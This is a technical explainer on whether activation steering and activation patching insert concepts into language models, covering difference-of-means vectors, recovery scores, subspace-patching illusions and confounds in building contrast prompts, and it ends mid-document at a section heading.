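# Whether activation steering inserts concepts into language model outputs, and how to test it

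## What it would mean to insert a concept into a language model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by changing the numbers it computes as it runs. The researcher leaves the model's weights and the user's prompt alone and adds a vector (a fixed list of numbers) partway through the computation. The vector is meant to represent a concept, such as weddings, honesty or the city of Paris. If the model then writes about Paris, the researcher may have inserted the concept of Paris into it. Whether that is the right description depends on how language models carry information and on what else could have produced the same text.

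### From tokens to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Braun (2025) uses the word "cat" as an example in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A tokenizer turns "cat" into an ID number, such as 1777, and a lookup table turns that number into a long list of numbers that encodes something about the word's meaning and grammar. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which revises it based on the other tokens in the text. The model converts the final list into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. It picks a token, perhaps "sleeps", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

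An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, an activation has 1,600 numbers. The layers share one running vector for each token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

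This additive design makes steering possible because a researcher can add a vector to the sum just as an earlier layer does.

### Concepts as directions

Adding numbers is easy. Knowing which numbers mean "Paris" takes a theory, and the usual one is the linear representation hypothesis. It treats an activation of 1,600 numbers as a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and proposes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. In the account that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives, an activation lies more or less far along thousands of directions at once, so that an input about the Matterhorn might score high on "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak" together. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) puts the same idea as a formula:

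h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept. If this formula were a complete description of h, inserting the concept of Paris would mean adding the term for Paris.

The linear representation hypothesis is still unproven. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which models represent all features as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is consistent with such counterexamples, but it doesn't imply that any particular concept has a direction, since a direction for gender is no evidence of a direction for Paris.

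The survey also describes a version from Park and colleagues that distinguishes measuring a concept from changing it. One direction may show whether a text is about Paris, and adding a vector along some direction may make the model write about Paris. Park and colleagues showed that the two directions correspond under the right mathematical definition of angle, but Lee and colleagues point out that this theory covers only the model's last layer. Most steering happens in the middle layers, where nobody has proved that a direction that works for measuring a concept also works for changing it.

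### Adding a vector

The operation itself fits on one line:

h′ = h + αv

Steering adds a multiple of the steering vector v to the activation h at a chosen layer and token, giving h′ = h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α subtracts the concept. The remaining layers then process h′ as usual.

Suppose a model is writing a story about a farmer who loses a goat in a snowstorm, which has nothing to do with cities or France. A researcher adds a "Paris" vector at a middle layer, at every token, as the model continues the story. Concept injection means adding the vector for a known concept in an unrelated context like this. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a Paris vector built from a few sentences in Chinese and English. Some of the sentences name Paris, while others only describe it, as in "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands". Ten sentences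 on neutral topics served as the baseline, and Tokyo as the matched comparison.

In one narrow sense the insertion cannot fail. If v has length 1, the position of the activation along the Paris direction is the dot product h · v, and after the injection it is

(h + αv) · v = h · v + α

So a detector at the injection point will read exactly α higher for Paris, whatever the model does afterwards. This increase follows from the addition itself, so it isn't evidence of how the model uses the vector. The later layers may build on the added vector, cancel it or be unaffected by it, and finding out which requires an experiment.

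### Where the method came from

Researchers did arithmetic on concepts well before they used it to steer language models. In word2vec, a 2013 system that gives each word one fixed vector, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Researchers working on image generators also found a direction that corresponds to smiles. Subramani and colleagues steered a language model with added vectors in 2022, but they had to run a new optimisation to find each vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues avoided that step in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran GPT-2 XL on two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference while the model continued some other text. After "I hate you because", the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you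 forever", which was the best of three attempts. At the best layer, a wedding vector raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. It also made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings. Turner and colleagues took such results as evidence that the model really uses these directions.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs of prompts instead of one. (This work is often cited as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), because the conference version gives the first author's surname as Rimsky.) They made each pair from a multiple-choice question, ending one copy with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and the second with the letter of the alternative answer, then averaged the differences in activations between the copies.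 They tested seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 Chat models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. Adding the sycophancy vector should have raised the average probability of the sycophantic answer, but lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. Braun, reviewing later work, reports similar unevenness across prompts, with steering often having the intended effect on average but no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular prompts.

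### Four things the claim could mean

Suppose adding the Paris vector changes the goat story. Saying that Paris is "in" the model could then mean at least four things, and evidence for a weaker meaning does not establish a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that the output changed. For example, the farmer finds the goat in a barn with the vector and in a ditch without it. Any added vector large enough to change a single token can cause such a difference, because each token becomes input for the next. A changed story is therefore almost no evidence that the vector inserted the concept of Paris.

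Saying that steering inserted a concept means more if words tied to the concept, such as "Paris", "Seine" and "boulevard", became more likely. Even a vector made with some care can fail to have this effect. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) made vectors for a list of 58 concepts, each from 64 pairs of passages, but had to leave out xylophones because that vector did not make the Qwen model talk about them. An internal measure can also change while the text stays much the same. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) covers experiments with vectors for mathematical concepts, in which the model reread its own steered text without steering and the experimenters measured how far its activations lay along the concept's direction. In one setting, steering raised this measure by 0.21 standard deviations. An LLM judge, a language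 model that scores the outputs, called the steered and unsteered texts "same" in 95 to 98 per cent of comparisons.

Most people would take inserting a concept to mean that the model uses it appropriately, both in the text and in what it infers from the text. Suppose a model is writing a story about a farmer and a goat on a mountain pasture, and we steer it toward Paris. If the story is now set in Paris and the farmer breaks a leg, he should call an ambulance on 15 or 112 rather than 911, even though neither number would be on a list of words associated with Paris. If the goat instead trots past the Eiffel Tower while still on the mountain pasture, the model is mentioning Paris but making very little use of the concept.

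Steering can add many more of a concept's words to a model's answers without working much better. In tests in *From Stories to Features* (2026), raising the steering strength from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the share of concept-associated words in Qwen3-8B's answers from 2.83 to 3.99 per cent, but the average score for how well the steering had worked rose only from 1.33 to 1.35. Across the 20 pairs of opposed concepts, the correlation between extra concept words and the steering score was a modest 0.36. Steering may also have trouble with stories about goats, because *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that whether steering carries over to a new task depends on how natural the steered trait is in that task.

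The strongest claim is that the model can report the concept as present in its own state. For example, when asked whether anything has been injected, it answers that something has, and that it is Paris. That answer alone does not establish the claim, because a vector that makes the word "Paris" likelier in the story also makes it likelier in the answer, and a model that has already written three sentences about the Seine can infer the concept from its own text. Having a separate system decode the activation and name the concept does not establish the claim either, since that shows only that the activation contains the information. A model could in principle pass this test while its story stayed the same, so this claim does not imply all three of the others, but it requires the most of the model.

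### Four other explanations

Suppose the steered story keeps mentioning Paris. At least four things could produce a result like this, or a high score on a test for it, without the model having acquired the concept in any interesting sense.

Perhaps any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. This is unlikely in the Paris example, because a random vector would rarely produce one particular city out of thousands of topics. It is much more plausible when the test has only a few possible outcomes, such as yes or no, or when the comparison vector is also meaningful (the Tokyo vector, for example, might also send the farmer to Paris). *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a "function vector", which is meant to make the model carry out a particular task, with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the function vector had a normalized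 effect of 0.824, and none of the four comparison vectors scored above 0.085. In a Qwen model, it scored 0.544, while three structured comparison vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector scored only 0.175 in the Qwen model, so an experimenter who had used only that comparison would have believed the effect was specific to the task.

Another possibility is that the vector only promotes certain words. The model gets its logits by multiplying the final activation by a matrix, W. Ignoring a rescaling step, a vector that reaches that point unchanged contributes

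W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

and the second term does not depend on the story at all. It is a fixed list of bonuses, high for "Paris" and perhaps for "French", handed out whether the farmer is in a snowstorm or at the dentist. Because the residual stream is a sum, part of a vector added in the middle of the model can travel straight to the end in this way. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) concludes from 24 families of concepts that this projection onto the output scores governs the steering effect. Success there meant a rise in the probability of one target token, which is the measure on which word promotion does best, so the result does not settle what happens in longer text. It does show that a respectable-looking success can need nothing more.

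A vector can also encode the answer format of the examples it was built from. If a Paris vector were built from quiz questions in which Paris was always option B, it might partly represent the letter "B". Panickssery and colleagues noted that their activations always separated by answer letter, whatever else they separated by. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in a task where models judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Success on the contradictory pairs nearly always coincided with the output "contradiction", so a vector built from successes minus failures could work as a "superficial label override".

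The natural check is to keep the vector fixed and reassign the labels. In the function-vector experiments, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them, and part of it stayed attached to the old literal label. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports that on one three-answer dataset the effect, averaged over four models, followed the meaning under all five reassignments of the letters. The result was less clear on a second dataset. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler problem. Its vector for "correct answer" favoured the correct answer on questions where the model already leaned that way, and the wrong answer where the model leaned towards the wrong one.

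Finally, damaged text can pass for the concept. At high enough strength, the goat story may collapse into "Paris Paris of the Paris", which would score highly on a word count. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers degraded the quality of open-ended answers, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers, so they limited their range of strengths. Internal measures can mislead too. In the experiments with mathematical concepts, strong steering *against* a concept should have lowered the readout for it, but instead raised it by 28 to 209 times its normal standard deviation. That is hard to reconcile with the model simply writing less about the concept.

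## Activation patching: copying an internal state from one run into another

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation recorded in another run. Researchers mostly use it to find where in a model a piece of information is located. It is also a way to put the concept of Paris into a model without building a Paris vector, because the new activation comes from a run in which the model processed text about Paris. Some papers call the same procedure causal tracing or interchange intervention, while *PatchBench* (2026) uses the name "activation patching" for a set of steering methods.

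### The procedure

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". By convention, the first is called "clean" and the second "corrupted", though both are ordinary prompts.

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations. The model should answer "Paris".
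2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record how strongly it prefers "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen layer and token, overwrite the activation with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Compare the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" with those from the two unpatched runs.

Researchers usually repeat steps 3 and 4 for many layers and tokens and plot the results as a map. The two prompts have to line up token by token. A deleted word shifts everything after it, so *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) limits its patching to misspelled and replaced words.

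The usual score is the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch recovers:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a margin, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If the margin is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the recovery is

(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

The patch has moved the margin three quarters of the way from its Rome value to its Paris value. The model prefers "Paris" as soon as the margin passes zero, which in this example happens at a recovery of one third. A recovery of three quarters therefore doesn't mean that the model answers "Paris" three quarters of the time.

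The score becomes erratic when the two unpatched margins are close. With margins of 0.3 and 0.1, a patch that moves the margin to 0.5 scores 2. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops such pairs, leaving 229 of 256 on one task.

A perfect score can also be trivial. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that copying the activations of every token at one layer always gives a recovery of exactly 1, because the later layers then receive nothing from the corrupted run. Copying the last token's activation after the last layer also gives exactly 1, since the model computes its answer from that activation alone. That patch copies the prediction "Paris" but not necessarily any information about France. Overwriting the landmark's tokens before the first layer amounts to editing the prompt. The informative patches are at the layers in between, where the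 model has processed the mention of the tower but has not yet determined its location.

### What the patch copies

A whole activation contains much more than one concept. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patch only traces what differs between the two prompts. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts are both in English and both concern the location of a landmark, so copying this shared information from one run to the other changes nothing. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would trace the language instead, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would trace which attribute the model retrieves.

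A recovery of 0.75 therefore shows that the copied activation carries some information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. That information might be the landmark, the city, the country or just the next word. Testing other pairs can narrow it down. For example, the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are different landmarks in the same city.

The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore "Paris", while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones were *necessary* for it. Suppose the model needs two components to answer correctly, one that recognises the tower and one that detects that the question is about a city. Restoring only one of them does not bring back the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it. If instead each of two components can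 supply the city by itself, restoring one is enough and corrupting one does no harm. Real models do have backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a result in which they compensated for about 70 per cent of what a disabled component had contributed, so that component looked less than a third as important as it was.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) generalises this worry. The measured effect of a patch includes interactions between the patched component and the states of all the others, and these interactions grow with the distance between the old and new activations. In GPT-2, when a component's importance depended on other components, patching sometimes missed the component and sometimes overstated its importance. A recovery score therefore measures a component's effect in a particular context, and we shouldn't read it as a fixed amount of "Paris" stored in that component.

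### Noise or new words, margins or probabilities

In early work on factual recall, experimenters kept the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" but added noise, in the form of large random numbers, to the vectors for the landmark's tokens. They then looked for clean activations that restored the answer "Paris". Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with replacing the landmark with another one.

They ran GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched its MLPs (the part of each layer that processes every token separately), five layers at a time. When they used noise, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16, where the model seemed to retrieve the fact, but the peak was barely noticeable when they replaced the landmarks instead. Across their settings, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

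A second experiment, using sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", suggests why. GPT-2 small should complete this sentence with "Mary". Certain attention heads, components that move information between tokens, find the right name and copy it. On clean prompts, they put an average weight of 0.58 on that name. When a name was replaced, the heads behaved the same way but with the two names swapped. When noise was added instead, they divided their attention almost evenly between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide them then recovered the whole margin under replacement (1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda tentatively suggest that noise puts the model into states unlike any that occur in normal use, and they recommend replacing tokens where possible.

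They also recommend using the margin rather than the probability of the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that reduce its performance on the name task. After a replacement, the probability of the original name was already down to 0.03, so either head could lower it by at most 0.03, and the probability measure missed one of them. The margin, which has no such lower limit, detected both. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability starts.

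The margin has a serious flaw too, because it can rise when the patch damages the model. The Colosseum run starts with a strong preference for "Rome". A patch that wrecked the computation and left the model indifferent between the two cities would move the margin from −2 to 0 and score 0.33, even though it carried no information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda point out this flaw and advise checking each answer's score as well as the difference. I would require that check of anyone who claims to have inserted a concept.

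Much of this advice is now common practice. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters, swaps "apple" for "ada" in its prompts and scores patches with logits because they give steadier results than probabilities. Patching has changed more for open-ended text. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single token's score is too narrow a measure of behaviours that must last through a long answer, such as following an instruction. They measure how closely an internal state aligns with a vector, the difference between the mean internal states for prompts with and without the instruction. This extends patching beyond quiz questions, but the result is only as reliable as the vector. They also warn that a component with a high patching score may merely collect or amplify a signal from earlier components.

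### Copying part of an activation

If Paris is a direction, copying all 1,600 numbers of an activation is overkill. Subspace patching copies only the position along a chosen direction v of length 1:

h′ = h + ((h_source − h) · v) v

Here h is the activation in the Colosseum run, and h_source is the activation in the Eiffel Tower run. The formula resembles steering, except that the two runs determine how much of v to add. Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction until the patch produces the desired answer.

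Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

x → (x, 0, x) → 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

In normal runs, the third unit alone determines the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Copying the third unit from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This second patch used the variation in the first unit to activate the second.

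Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small on the name task. They trained one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream, and measured how much of the margin in favour of the right name each patch removed. A patch that removes 100 per cent of the margin makes the two names equally likely.

| What they copied | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
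| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction, without the part that the relevant later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, all three patches work. In the MLP, the trained direction has a large effect, but most of it disappears when the direction's inert part is removed. Copying the whole MLP state makes the model slightly *more* confident in the right name. In a similar experiment on facts, directions that made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also failed both checks.

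Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They show that the check for an inert part also rejects the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees is genuine. The output weights (0, 2, 1) combine the second and third units, so part of the third unit's direction counts as inert, and removing that part lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. The MLP patch flipped only 4.2 per cent of GPT-2's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so any direction that forced the answer "Rome" would pass.

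The original paper already addresses some of these criticisms. It concedes that the labels in the toy network are artificial, because rotating the hidden units swaps their roles. It also argues that one component among several can matter without flipping any answers, and it tested the name experiment on new names and sentence templates. Wu and colleagues still seem right about the inert-part check and the facts experiment. The −8 per cent result is harder to dismiss. If copying everything in the MLP doesn't help, the 46.7 per cent from copying one direction can hardly measure what the MLP normally contributes.

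Tanyel and Ayvaz generalize this comparison. For small changes to an activation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has the opposite effect. Suppose that changing the prompt moves an activation by (1, 0), and that the margin rises by 1 for each unit moved along either coordinate. Copying the whole change raises the margin by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the activation by about (0.854, 0.354) and raises the margin by 1.207. The extra increase comes from moving along the second coordinate, which changing the prompt does not affect.

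Training that keeps rewarding a larger effect favours such directions. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, the typical DAS score is two to three times that of copying the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of changing the prompt instead of maximising the answer, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that DAS has found the concept.

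*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this danger by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when easily detectable pathways were present during training, 81 to 100 per cent of the DAS directions' successes came mainly through those pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the figure was at most 7 per cent for GPT-2, which has a strong signal of its own for that task. The experiment doesn't measure how common natural pathways are, but it shows that training can use a shortcut when one is available.

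### Reading a state by patching it into another prompt

The receiving prompt need not resemble the source prompt. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) patches an activation into a prompt designed to make the model describe it. One such prompt lists names with short descriptions, such as Syria as a country in the Middle East and Leonardo DiCaprio as an American actor, and ends with a placeholder "x". The patched activation replaces the one for "x", and the model continues the text. Activations from the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" lead the model to describe Wales, the country, when they come from the earliest layers, and Diana when they come from somewhat later ones. The model seems to combine the words into a representation of the person over several layers.

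This gives much more information than a margin between two cities, and the method can also move an intermediate concept into a later step of reasoning. But a prompt full of descriptions makes another description likely whatever the activation contains, so the experimenter should also try activations from unrelated text. Even a correct description of Paris doesn't show whether the original run used the concept.

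### States the model produced and states it may never produce

A whole-activation patch has a major advantage over steering because it inserts an activation that the model actually computed at that layer for some input. But this is guaranteed only at the patched position. Copying the Eiffel Tower's activation into a run about the Colosseum leaves information about the Colosseum at the other tokens, and the model can behave oddly on such mixtures. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, which used film reviews, copying only the activations for the adjective and the verb at two layers of Pythia-410m had about 120 per cent of the effect of switching the entire review.

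Copying only part of an activation loses even the local guarantee. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the model's natural states fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

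Steering doesn't guarantee that the resulting activation is one the model would produce naturally. Adding a difference of means once to the average activation without Paris would produce the average with Paris. But the activation in the middle of a goat story is not the average without Paris, so the sum is different too, and a greater strength moves it further. Even an average of natural activations may be unnatural. For example, if a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, their average is at the center, where there are no days.

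An unnatural state isn't necessarily a problem. Grant and colleagues point out that if the later weights filter out the unnatural part, it doesn't change the output. It becomes a problem when it activates a pathway that normal inputs leave inactive. Liu and Chen looked for this in unmodified models by forcing later neurons back into their normal ranges and measuring how much of the margin disappeared. None of the successful whole-activation patches depended heavily on neurons outside those ranges. With added difference-of-means vectors, at most 0.2 per cent of successes did in any model and task. This is reassuring for steering, but the check detected at most 2.6 per cent of planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. The tasks were also choices between two words, which is very different from steering a story about a goat to include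 Paris.

Steering does have an advantage over patching. An activation copied from "The Eiffel Tower is in" also carries information about the tower, the grammar of the sentence and the expectation of a place name, so if the model then puts the farmer in Paris, it's hard to know which of these caused it. A steering vector is supposed to exclude all of them. One could combine the strengths of both methods by writing a second version of the goat story, set in Paris, and copying its activations into the run on the original story, at the layer and tokens where the vector is added. If the vector makes "Paris" much more likely than the copied activations do, it probably has an effect that reading about Paris does not.

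## How a steering vector for a concept is built

Researchers build most steering vectors by recording a model's activations on text with the concept and on text without it, then subtracting the second set from the first. This removes what the two texts share but keeps whatever differs between them, including differences the researchers didn't notice. Other methods train the vector to produce a chosen output or find it among the model's own components.

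### One pair of prompts

The quickest method needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", or "weddings" and a blank. Turner and colleagues padded the shorter prompt until both had the same number of tokens, then subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at each token position. This gave one vector per position, which they added to the activations for a matching stretch of the user's prompt instead of those for every token. When they used single words for a range of topics, GPT-3.5 classified the steered text as on topic about 5 to 20 per cent more often than unsteered text, for every topic except art.

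Another pair was "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The added "do not" shifts the later words, so they no longer line up across the two sentences. If each word is one token, the vector at the fourth position is roughly "weddings" minus "talk", and at the sixth it is padding minus "weddings". The fourth therefore pushes towards weddings and the sixth pushes away from them. The steering still worked, and the model started talking about an episode of "Wedding Season". But a single pair leaves no way to reduce such misalignments by averaging over other pairs.

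### Difference of means

The most common method uses many prompts and subtracts averages:

v = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ⁺) − (1/m) Σ h(xⱼ⁻)

Here the x⁺ are n prompts with the concept, the x⁻ are m prompts without it, and h is the activation at a chosen layer and token position, often the last token. Every layer and position gives a different vector, so the formula produces a set of candidates (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*). Researchers often pick the one that steers best.

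Suppose activations had only three numbers, and that these conveniently stood for Paris, the length of the prompt and the formality of the text. (Real activations don't come labelled.) Two prompts about Paris and two baseline prompts of the same length might give:

| | Paris | Length | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prompt 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Paris prompt 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Baseline prompt 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
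| Baseline prompt 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The averages are (4, 2, 2) and (0, 2, 2), so

v = (4, 2, 2) − (0, 2, 2) = (4, 0, 0)

The vector represents only the concept of Paris. The two sides of each pair also differ in formality, by −2 in the first pair and +2 in the second, but these differences cancel when averaged.

Now make the Paris prompts longer than the baseline prompts, so that their second number is 5 instead of 2:

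v = (4, 5, 2) − (0, 2, 2) = (4, 3, 0)

This vector has a norm of 5, and length accounts for 36 per cent (9/25) of the squared norm. Adding it to the story about the goat moves the activation 4 units towards Paris and 3 units towards "long text". If the story then ends early, the Paris component may not be the cause. Adding a thousand more pairs would not remove the length component if the Paris prompts were always longer, because averaging only removes differences that vary from pair to pair.

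Comparing the differences from each pair doesn't catch the problem either, because the contamination makes them more similar. With prompts of equal length, the two differences are (4, 0, −2) and (4, 0, 2), and their cosine similarity (which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones) is 0.6. With the longer Paris prompts, they are (4, 3, −2) and (4, 3, 2), and the similarity rises to 0.72.

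An average also gives more weight to pairs with long difference vectors. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a vector meant to make a model constantly mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and found that a few of the differences were about ten times as long as the rest. When they scaled every difference to length 1 before averaging, the best steering score on Google's Gemma 3 27B rose by 6.5 points on a 100-point scale. The same step didn't reliably help on the two other models they tested.

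Finally, a difference of means misses any difference between the two sets of prompts that leaves their averages equal. If the Paris prompts had formalities of 0 and 4 and the baseline prompts were all at 2, the vector would contain no formality, even though the two sets differ in it. Pham and colleagues map activations into a much larger space with a random matrix and a nonlinear function, subtract the averages and add the vector there, and then map the result back. They prove, for a simplified model of activations, that this can recover such differences. But a method that captures more of the differences between two sets of prompts will presumably capture more of the unintended ones too.

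### Writing better contrasts

Besides length, the prompts can differ in syntax, shared wording, answer format and how the task is framed (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026, *AutoLexSteer*). A behaviour such as refusal has a natural contrast in compliance, but a word like "bank" has none, so whoever writes the baseline prompts has to make one up.

To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they ask the model to guess a word from the clues "money, finance, teller, account", and then from the clues "money, finance, bonds, reserve". Both prompts have the same instruction and format, and the shared clues keep them on the same subject. The steering vector is the average difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token.

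For each of 15 common nouns, including "bank", "clinic", "guilt" and "luck", an automatic procedure takes related words from WordNet (a database of English word meanings), and GPT-4o keeps those that a player might confuse with the target. GPT-4o then writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pairing of the target with a related word. Filters remove lists that give the answer away, pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens, pairs that fail a second check by GPT-4o, near-duplicates, and pairs whose two lists a simple classifier can't tell apart using the model's activations. About 130 of the 500 pairs remain.

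Wang and colleagues tested the vectors on unfinished sentences in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o scored how far the steered continuation shifted toward the target, from 0 for no improvement to 2 for a clear shift. For comparison, they took the difference between the two words' input embeddings and scaled it to the steering vector's norm.

| What the unfinished sentence suggests | Clue-list vector | Lookup-table vector |
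|---|---|---|
| The target word ("bank") | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| The related word ("treasury") | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| An unrelated word | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The second row is the better test, because in the first the unsteered model already tends to supply the target word. A score of 0.66 is below the judge's rating for a partial shift, but the examples show that the two vectors had different kinds of effect. Given "The government moved public reserves to the", the unsteered model continued with "treasury". The clue-list vector changed this to "bank for safekeeping", while the lookup-table vector produced "bank of the river, away from the rising flood", which has the right word but the wrong meaning. The lookup-table vector also made the text far less fluent, raising perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model) by about ten times as much as the clue-list vector did, or more.

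None of this shows that clue lists are cleaner than ordinary contrast prompts, because the lookup-table vector isn't made from prompts. A smaller experiment on behaviours comes closer, since it compared clue-list vectors with vectors built from multiple-choice questions in the manner of Panickssery and colleagues. On requests that the model ought to refuse, the clue-list vector raised the refusal score from 0.46 to 1.66, and the multiple-choice vector raised it to 1.36. On harmless requests, the clue-list vector raised the score from 0.08 to 0.28, and the multiple-choice vector raised it to 0.58. The results for honesty versus sycophancy were similar. The clue-list vectors therefore had more of the intended effect and less of the unintended one, as we would expect if they contained less irrelevant content. But the two methods differ in many ways, and the experiment can't show which difference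 mattered. Another limitation is that GPT-4o wrote the clues, generated many of the test prompts and judged the answers, although its scores agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 200.

The low scores on unrelated sentences are what Wang and colleagues wanted, because their vector is meant to turn "treasury" into "bank" without changing text about clinics. The same scores would be a failure for concept injection, because a vector made from a narrow contrast may have little effect in a story about a goat, at least at the strength Wang and colleagues used.

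The vector also depends heavily on the contrast word. Wang and colleagues built five vectors for "bank" by separately subtracting "treasury", "lender", "brokerage", "exchange" and "fund". Such vectors had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4, so they partly share a direction, but each largely reflects its own comparison word. Averaging the five vectors for each target raised the score on sentences suggesting any of the related words to 0.79. The score was 0.59 for related words not used to make the vectors.

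### One concept against many words

If each comparison word leaves its own mark, one can subtract many at once. A common recipe for concept injection records the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about Paris", then subtracts the average activation for the same prompt with other words in place of "Paris":

v = h("Tell me about Paris") − average of h("Tell me about w") over many words w

The subtraction cancels the instruction and the format almost completely, and researchers can produce vectors for hundreds of concepts without writing any contrast prompts. The vector keeps everything that distinguishes "Paris" from an average word in the list. If the list contains ordinary nouns such as "bread" and "justice", that includes being a city, being a proper name and having a capital letter, all of which a vector for Tokyo would also contain. If the list contains only cities, the vector loses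 most of these shared features, but also some of what people would consider part of the concept of Paris. The recipe also uses only one prompt for the concept, so the vector includes any peculiarity of that prompt.

### Principal components

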